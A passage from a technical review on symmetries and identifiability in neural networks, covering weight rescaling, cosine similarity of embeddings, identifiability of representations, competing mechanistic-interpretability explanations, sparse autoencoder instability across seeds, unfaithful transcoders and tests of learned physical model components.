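| Quantity | Can it change while the output stays the same? |
|---|---|
| One entry of a query, key or value vector | Yes |
| The size of W_Q, or the length of a query | Yes |
| The size of a ReLU neuron's input weights | Yes |
| One coordinate of a rotatable residual stream | Yes |
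| The size of a ReLU neuron's input weights times the size of its output weights | Not by rescaling or reordering |
| W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V | Only if the residual stream changes too |
| The score between two given tokens | Not by any change described above |
| The function that the network computes | No |

Raw weight size can mislead in practice. Suppose an engineer compresses a network by deleting every weight smaller than 1.5. In the ReLU neuron above, this deletes the first input weight, which is 1. In the rescaled neuron the same weight is 3, and the rule deletes nothing.

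The product W_QᵀW_K is safer to study than W_Q or W_K, but rotating the residual stream by a matrix G turns it into G W_QᵀW_K Gᵀ. This changes its individual entries but not its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. In a model with RoPE, the product gives the attention score only when the query and key are at the same position. However, RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions in the queries and keys at different speeds, so the pairs can't be mixed without changing the scores, and each pair's share of a score is well defined.

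The output doesn't fully determine the attention scores, because adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change the softmax. Similarly, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the preferences they predict. Without RoPE, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, so a bias term in the keys has no effect on the output.

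Symmetries can also make two networks look more different than they are. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small six-layer models several times, keeping the rest fixed, and found that the loss rose as they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to another. Matching up the heads left 62% to 91% of this rise, depending on the dataset. When they also aligned the queries, keys and values inside each head, only about 7% to 12% remained. Most of the rise therefore came from symmetries that don't affect the output. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, the rise remained despite extensive searches for an alignment, which may mean that the models differed or that the alignment was too crude.

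### Cosine similarity between embeddings

Recommender systems represent each user and each item, such as a film, by a learned vector called an embedding. The dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts how much the user will like the item. Engineers often reuse the item embeddings to find similar items, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that these cosines can be arbitrary.

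Suppose one user rates two films 4 and 2, and another rates them 2 and 4. All three models in the table predict these ratings exactly.

| User 1 | User 2 | Film 1 | Film 2 | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (0.3, 1) | (0.3, −1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| (3, 0.1) | (3, −0.1) | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 |

The films look unrelated in the first model, almost identical in the second and almost opposite in the third. Each model multiplies one coordinate of the film embeddings by some number and divides the same coordinate of the user embeddings by that number. In matrix form, if A and B contain the learned parameters behind the user and item embeddings, AD and BD⁻¹ give the same predictions for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change how similar the films look, because rotations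 preserve angles.

Whether training determines the cosines uniquely depends on the penalty that keeps the parameters small. One of the two common penalties that Steck and colleagues compare is on the size of the product ABᵀ, which D doesn't affect, so any D is as good as any other. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

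The other choice penalises the user and item embeddings separately and gives unique cosines. For the ratings above, a very weak penalty of this kind gives a cosine of 0.5, while a stronger one, which adds the sum of the squared entries to the squared error, gives 0.67. The cosine therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this is the best measure of similarity.

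They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable choices of D produced very different similarity patterns from the same trained model. To avoid this problem, they suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing the predictions for users or items rather than their embeddings. They prove their results only for linear models but expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. For text embeddings, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) provides a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model.

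### When a basis is not arbitrary

A basis is a choice of coordinate axes, and some parts of a network do single out particular axes. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it doesn't commute with a general rotation. For example, ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *GaugeQuant* notes that, for this reason, the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of a transformer's hidden neurons, although they can absorb a rotation of its values.

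It therefore makes sense to ask what a particular hidden neuron responds to, although its position in the list and, with ReLU, its scale are arbitrary. The neuron may still respond to a mix of unrelated things, because a preferred axis comes from the network's computation and need not match a human concept.

Training can favour certain axes even where the function doesn't. Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so on the first update all weights move by about the same amount. Ignoring sign and scale, a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step of (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), which also leads to a step of (1, 1), and rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0). The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes. The direction of a plain gradient descent step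 doesn't, because the step is proportional to the gradient.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this with twin transformers learning addition modulo 47. The twins started with the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated, and both saw the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, they stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as twins that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. Rotating a head can't change that product, so the twins had learned different attention patterns, not just rotated weights for the same pattern.

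An arbitrary choice at the start can thus make a real difference later. Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes, since *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of all their parameters. Meaningful individual coordinates in a residual stream may therefore be an effect of the optimiser. Such coordinates can be useful for studying that model, but a rotated copy with the same output would lack them.

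### Models with exactly the same predictions

Two separately trained networks may differ by more than the symmetries above. But if their predictions are identical, their last layers are often closely related. Language models and many image classifiers compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token, as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. The vector f(x) is the network's final representation of the input, and g(y) is a learned vector for each output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that, under a condition on the variety of outputs, f is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

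1. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outputs a and b is f(x)·[g(a) − g(b)], because the sum in the denominator cancels. If a second model (f*, g*) gives the same probabilities, it gives the same value.
2. Suppose the representations have M entries. Choose M pairs of outputs and collect the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second model in L*. Then Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x) for every x.
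3. If L and L* are invertible, f(x) = L⁻ᵀL*ᵀf*(x). The matrix L⁻ᵀL*ᵀ is the same for every input.

Step 3 requires the differences to point in M independent directions, so the model needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough, since they have tens of thousands of possible tokens and representations of perhaps a few thousand entries. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-entry representation has too few outputs.

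A linear map preserves whether a weighted sum of a representation's entries can predict some property of the text, and whether two differences between representations are parallel. It doesn't preserve lengths or angles, so models with identical predictions can differ in every cosine similarity.

Roeder and colleagues tested the result on networks that match patches of images. The linear similarity between separately trained networks grew with more training, more data and larger networks. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models were more alike at the last layer than at three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because their predictions aren't identical and their representations differ in length, but the pattern is consistent with it.

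In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the requirements of equal length and varied outputs. Suppose the third entry of g(y) is the same for every token. The third entry of f(x) then adds the same amount to every token's score. This doesn't change the softmax output, so that entry can be any function of the text. They prove that if two models make the same predictions, an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect those predictions, and the rest is unconstrained.

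This helps to explain a familiar observation about language models, that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that matters, the two differences are parallel exactly when

log [p(easy|x) / p(easiest|x)] = β log [p(lucky|x) / p(luckiest|x)]

for every text x, with the same nonzero number β. This is a statement about predictions, so it holds for all models that make the same predictions or for none. Marconato and colleagues prove similar all-or-none results for other linear properties, such as whether a simple linear formula can read the language of a text from its representation, as long as the property involves only the part that matters.

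Researchers also find parallel differences in the full vectors, although the theory doesn't guarantee them there. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models in use may satisfy the condition on varied outputs after all, or that the training method or architecture favours tidy representations. Their theorem assumes that two models share a vocabulary and assign exactly the same probability to every possible text. Two models trained on the same data would satisfy the second assumption only if both matched the true distribution perfectly.

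### Models with nearly the same predictions

Real models at best come close to this, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that coming close isn't enough. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log probability, weighted by how likely each output is. Unlikely outputs therefore barely affect it. If one model gives an output a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence. But the logarithm of the probability changes by 6.9, and the proof above relies on these logarithms.

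The construction places the vectors g(y) around a circle, with the representations of each class clustered near the matching vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle. Lengthening the vectors makes both models assign higher probability to the same answers, so their predictions converge while the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average linear correlation between the two sets of representations stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

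The team saw a similar result when it trained two classifiers with two-entry representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were also far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equally accurate models can have different representations, but the evidence that this can happen when predictions are nearly equal comes from the theorem and the simulation.

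Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models' predictions, based on how much the differences in log probability vary, and prove that a small distance guarantees similar representations. The guarantee is loose, and the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to ensure any similarity. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related guarantee for models whose logits, the scores before softmax, are close. A small KL divergence also guarantees similarity if no probability falls below a fixed minimum. But this guarantee weakens as the minimum shrinks, and language models give most tokens a tiny probability in any given context.

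These theorems all concern the final representation, but much interpretability research studies earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to those layers with a result that holds approximately and up to rigid transformations, which preserve distances.

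## Competing explanations of one trained network

Several explanations of how a trained network works can fit equally well, even though anyone with a copy can read every weight and record every activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a network by describing its computation as a simpler algorithm and identifying which parts of the network carry out each step. To test whether the field's criteria single out one explanation, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the candidates.

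### Circuit first or algorithm first

The first of two common strategies is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that contains a path from inputs to outputs. Its error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, with the rest of the network deleted, gives a different answer from the full network. Researchers then give each neuron in the circuit a meaning, such as "both inputs are 1". These meanings must be consistent, which means that translating one layer's activations into meanings and then applying the proposed algorithm must give the same result as running the network to the next layer and translating there.

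The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a candidate set of neurons, researchers run the network on one input, record the neurons' activations, and set them to those values while the network processes another input. They also swap the corresponding intermediate value in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

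The XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how explanations can compete. This network computes it:

n₁ = ReLU(2 − A − B),  n₂ = ReLU(1.5 − A − B),  output = 3n₁ − 4n₂.

| Inputs A, B | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way to compute XOR is to check that the inputs are not both 1 (NAND) and not both 0 (the opposite of NOR). If n₁ > 0.5 means that NAND is true and n₂ > 1 means that NOR is true, the network follows this algorithm. But n₁ > 1.5 could equally mean that NOR is true, and n₂ > 0.25 that NAND is true. This second interpretation is also consistent, but it swaps the two neurons' roles.

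A swap distinguishes the two interpretations here. If we copy n₁ = 0 from the run with inputs 1 and 1 into the run with inputs 0 and 1, where n₂ = 0.5, the output becomes −2, which counts as 0. The first interpretation predicts this, because the swap makes NAND false. The second predicts that the output stays at 1, because the swap only replaces one false NOR with another. The first interpretation correctly predicts the output for every possible swap.

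Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a trained network. One circuit they list in full has 24 consistent interpretations, and two of its neurons can exchange the roles of NAND and NOR.

### Counting the explanations

Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contains 85 circuits with zero error, which have an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy, the team tried two algorithms by hand. Both passed every swap, in a total of 159 different placements. The search for interpretations missed some candidates because it matched each logic gate to only one neuron.

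The team then repeated the experiment with many networks, training each until its loss fell below a fixed cutoff.

| Change | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median count rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median count rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns more gates at once | Count falls, up to four gates | Count falls, up to four gates |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average circuits fall from 52.3 to 28.6, but total interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
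| Training continues to a much lower loss | No clear change once the loss is below 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms |

As the layers grew, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found four that passed every swap, in 12 placements, but all four are variations on a single idea. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0, which is equivalent, and it uses the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two add a second, redundant check that at least one input is 1.

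The placements differ more substantially. Two different neurons each passed as the one that represents "at least one input is 1". An explanation that names only one of them is incomplete, because swaps in the other also have the predicted effect.

The circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations in the same network. The two searches cover different sets of algorithms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that swaps exclude many interpretations that consistency alone allows.

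### From small networks to large ones

The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a behaviour consists of an algorithm and its location in the network.
2. Researchers accept an explanation if it meets one of the criteria above.
3. In small networks, many different explanations meet these criteria perfectly.
4. The criteria therefore don't determine a unique explanation.
5. The same is true of large networks.

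The counts establish step 3 for the networks tested, apart from the duplicates, and step 4 follows. Step 5 is an extrapolation, supported by the steep rise in the counts with network size and by one larger test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with several hundred neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last four layers, which contain only ten neurons. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduce the output of these layers. Each one, joined to all the earlier layers, is a circuit for the full network. However, these circuits differ only within those ten neurons, so the test provides little evidence about large layers.

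There are also reasons to expect fewer explanations in a large model. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has to fit only four cases, while a language model handles an enormous variety of text. The number of explanations also fell when a network learned several gates. But researchers usually explain one narrow behaviour at a time, using a narrow set of prompts, and they accept circuits that only approximately match the model, so more explanations qualify.

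Nobody can list every circuit in a large model, so evidence of competing explanations has to come from other methods, such as searching for alignments between an algorithm and the model's activations.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

In a language model, a value that an algorithm uses may depend on many neurons. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and swap the transformed coordinates instead of individual neurons. They train the map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy. The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of an alignment doesn't require one.

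Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible function is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs it. The theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
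- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The map can work like a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them and write the value the algorithm would compute into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination of values to activations that produce the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so the alignment gives no information about how the network does so. Nonlinear factor models have a similar problem, since almost any set of factors can fit when arbitrary functions are allowed.

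Sutter and colleagues experimented with sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". Their algorithm determines which of the first two names is repeated, then outputs the other. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, of which only the two larger ones learned the task. With a neural network as the map, alignment accuracy reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The algorithm also aligned, less accurately, with the two smaller trained models, which can't do the task.

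Some alignments may still be meaningful. Accuracy was low on test sentences with names that weren't in the map's training data, so the map had probably memorised names. Rotations can't memorise as much, and their accuracy on the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust rotations more for this reason, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. An alignment is evidence about a network only to the extent that there are independent reasons for restricting the map, and those reasons are themselves a hypothesis about how networks store information.

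### Feature dictionaries and random seeds

Researchers who have no algorithm in mind often start with a sparse autoencoder. It approximates an activation vector h by a sum of features,

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F,

where b is a fixed vector, the directions dᵢ form the dictionary, and the strengths zᵢ are zero or positive. For any one input, most of them are zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on the strengths).

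A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths.

The loss depends only on accuracy and sparsity, so dictionaries that are equally good at both have the same loss. Suppose activations of length 1 point equally often in every direction of a plane, and the autoencoder has three features for this plane and uses one at a time. Features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees leave an average squared error of 0.29, and so do features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries cover the same plane, but their nearest features are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5.

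Sparsity can also favour a less natural dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Using both to represent "short" requires two active features. If the "short" feature absorbs part of the general one, a single active feature is enough, but the general feature then fails to detect "short", even though the word starts with S.

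In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of a small Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, first comparing the weights that detect features and then the directions dᵢ. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features from the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

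Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched features have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. One dictionary can therefore miss meaningful features that another finds.

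In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the second group shrank but levelled off near 8%.

These unstable features matter less individually. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than deleting stable features, even though four times as many unstable features were deleted to allow for their lower activity. They also tend to capture superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

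Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the space they covered did. The main directions among one run's unstable features described those of other runs almost as well as its own. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 unrestricted features and 20 features that all lay in one plane. The unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, and the ones in the plane only about a quarter of the time. So autoencoders can find the right plane and still divide it up differently from run to run, as in the example with 60 degrees. The team cautions that some unstable features in real models may arise in other ways.

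Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights learned few stable features, but automatic explanations of their features could still score highly. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something the network learned.

### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should judge autoencoders partly by whether separate training runs agree, rather than accept disagreement as inevitable. Otherwise, each new run requires new interpretations, and nobody can replicate a circuit built from features that don't reappear. They measure agreement by the average cosine similarity of features paired across runs, which reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a small Pythia model.

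The average similarity of 0.80 is more compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it looks, because an average can include many poor matches. In these dictionaries, about 17% of pairs had a similarity below 0.58. The rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96, so a rare but important feature could easily be unreliable.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that the true features can be recovered. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features, if both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of examples and, within each dictionary, no two different combinations of k features produce the same vector. In a test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, a TopK autoencoder learned features with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones.

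Real autoencoders don't satisfy these conditions. The ones that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 leave about 11% of the variation unexplained. The theorem also relies on a set of

k × (number of ways to choose k features)²

examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, this number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

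The results depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four types with similar numbers of active features. The first penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
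|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Here the most stable type has the least accurate reconstructions. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the simple penalty, whose many rarely active features lowered its average. They used a different model and measure, and chose each type's settings to maximise consistency, so it remains unclear which type is best.

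Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary by combining features from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly retraining the result. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and nearly as accurate, but building it requires training several autoencoders first.

Neither agreement nor disagreement between runs proves whether the learned features are correct. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on data with 80 true ones, the best matches had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The extra features gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same thing.

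Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, and recommend publishing stability alongside reconstruction error. They also describe a method that retrains the language model together with its autoencoder and forces the features to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the decomposition of its activations unique. This produces a new model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't show which features the original model used.

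### Replacement models with a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Both use only a few active features for each input. Researchers can replace some of a model's layers with transcoders and trace the steps of this replacement model instead of the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces its layer's output from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original's predictions. A transcoder can do well on both measures and still work differently from the layer it replaces.

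*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple case. The original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input separately, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learns to do the same. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that the original layer lacks, which detects p and outputs all of it at once.

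The reason is sparsity, since handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each 1, while the memorised version takes only one. For instance, a feature that adds p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to the output gives the right answer for p if the other features are inactive. But if x₁ rises to 1.1, all three outputs rise to 1.1, whereas in the original layer only the first does.

This difference suggests penalising mismatches between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match between Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where features overlap.

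An ordinary transcoder replaces only one layer, which limits how far its mechanism can depart from the original's. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further because its features can write to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the two XORs in the first layer and the AND in the second. The trained transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table that supplied the final answer directly. The original network no longer gives the right answer if the single neuron in its second layer is deleted.

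This shortcut lowers the training loss because a new feature in the second layer adds to the sparsity penalty, while letting an existing feature write to another layer adds little or nothing. If the penalty depends on the length of a feature's output vectors joined into one, a feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two separate features would have a total penalty of 2.

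The evidence from real language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, circuits from a cross-layer transcoder depended almost entirely on the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce both results, but the results don't prove that the transcoders took them. Training for sparse weights may not solve the problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that circuits pruned from language models whose weights are mostly zero can misrepresent the models' computations.

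Researchers sometimes still rely on matching outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for the circuits behind a behaviour in models of four sizes and found none in the smallest. The paper rules out a poor decomposition as the reason because the replacement model's top prediction agreed with the original's 98.7% of the time. But the Boolean transcoder agreed with its original every time and still lacked a step that the original performs. High agreement makes a badly fitted replacement less likely, but the replacement could still be missing a step.

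### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One answer is that a network has a single correct explanation and that better criteria would let us find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this explanation is unique and identify it with the computations the network performs on its learned representations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's own. Many of the rival explanations above are only behaviourally faithful.

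Their formal definition requires the explanation's intermediate activations to match the network's in every layer, over a given set of inputs. This would exclude an explanation that gets the right answer through different intermediate activations, but not the Boolean lookup table, which reproduces both layers' activations for all 16 inputs. The definition therefore also needs a requirement about what happens when someone changes one of the steps.

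Another proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and a difference of one neuron seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A more serious problem is that a preference for simplicity can lead to the wrong mechanism. In the replacement models, both the memorised feature and the lookup table arose because training favoured sparse solutions.

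Causal criteria are more promising. Barez and colleagues ask whether deleting a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. That would reveal the flaw in the lookup table explanation, which assigns no role to the second layer. Stricter causal tests reduce the number of explanations, as the swaps did for XOR, but no one has proved that they reduce it to one.

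Explanations of a network can differ without competing if they describe it at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical process that carries it out. "The network computes XOR", "it checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0" and "it multiplies these matrices" can all be true of the same network. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and kept the behaviour and the type of explanation fixed so that their candidates would actually compete. A difference in level therefore can't explain their result, although it may resolve disagreements between researchers who ask different questions.

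On the pragmatic view, an explanation must be useful but need not be unique. Paulo and Belrose regard a feature dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. If two dictionaries suggest different features for suppressing an unwanted behaviour and both work, a developer can use either.

In a discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one of its researchers pointed out that repeated addition and long multiplication are different procedures, even though they give the same product for all whole numbers. A reader replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. But which procedure the network uses also matters to an engineer who alters it, because removing the step that carries digits would break long multiplication but not repeated addition.

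Some researchers hope to support safety claims by listing all of a model's features and using the list to show, for example, that the model will never lie. This requires a complete dictionary, not just one in which every feature is useful. Finding no feature for deception in one dictionary can't establish that the model has none, because a dictionary trained with a different random seed might contain one.

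## How to test whether a component is right

As Koopmans and Reiersol observed, wrong components become a problem when part of the system changes. Suppose a model of the earlier spring and drag has learned an offset of h = 3. To simulate thinner or thicker air, an engineer multiplies the learned drag by a number s. The total force becomes

−∇V − h + s(f + h) = −∇V + sf + (s − 1)h.

The last term is the error, which is zero only at s = 1, the air in which the recording took place. The real body comes to rest at x = 0 in any air, but the model's predictions differ.

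| Drag multiplied by | Error in the force | Predicted resting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.1 | −2.7 | −1.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

### Combining parts of two models

Suppose models A and B both fit perfectly, with offsets h_A and h_B. The drag from A is f + h_A, and the potential from B exerts the force −∇V − h_B. Together they give

F + h_A − h_B.

Each model was exact on its own, but with offsets of 3 and −1, combining them produces a constant force error of 4, which moves the spring's resting position by 2.

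Zhu and colleagues tried this kind of recombination. They trained one model on a simple potential with a complicated magnetic field, and another on a complicated potential with a simpler field. The drag law was the same in both. They then combined the magnetic field and drag from the first model with the potential from the second. In their plots, this combination followed the true path more closely than models in which only the field or only the potential was correct.

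Offsets could not spoil this experiment, because the drag −vD(v) and the magnetic force are both zero at rest and the training data included slow motion. With an unrestricted drag network f(v), the experiment could have succeeded only if the two offsets matched.

Recombination can't detect an error that both models share. If both recordings were made in the same steady wind, and both models include its constant push in the potential, then recombining their parts will still give correct predictions.

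### Predicting new motions

Gonzalez compared optimisers on his chaotic oscillator and measured both the training error and how far the learned curves were from the true ones.

| Optimiser | Training error | Error in friction curve | Error in spring curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0011 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent, momentum 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| Gradient descent, momentum 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.294 | 0.298 |

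Changing the optimiser from Adam to gradient descent with momentum 0.99 barely raises the training error but increases the component errors about twentyfold. In the last row, the two curves have almost equal errors, which suggests that most of the error is a constant shifted from one curve to the other. Testing on new data would not reveal such a shift.

New data can expose a wrong model form, but only if the conditions differ enough. The friction term of the van der Pol oscillator, μ(x² − 1)v, depends on both position and velocity. Suppose a motor keeps the oscillator on the orbit x = a cos t. Its velocity is then −a sin t, so x² = a² − v² at every moment, and

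μ(x² − 1)v = μ(a² − 1)v − μv³.

The right-hand side depends only on velocity, so a model that wrongly assumes friction of that kind can fit the recording perfectly. It will also pass a test on more data from the same orbit.

Gonzalez and Lara found that both forms may reach a low training error. They fitted the two forms to one recording of a simulated van der Pol oscillator, then simulated a motion with a different starting point and a stronger, slightly faster driving force. The correct form stayed close to the true motion throughout, while the velocity-only form followed it for about one unit of time and then diverged quickly.

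### Three checks on a model's form

Gonzalez organises such tests into three loops. Failing any of them sends the researcher back to choose another form.

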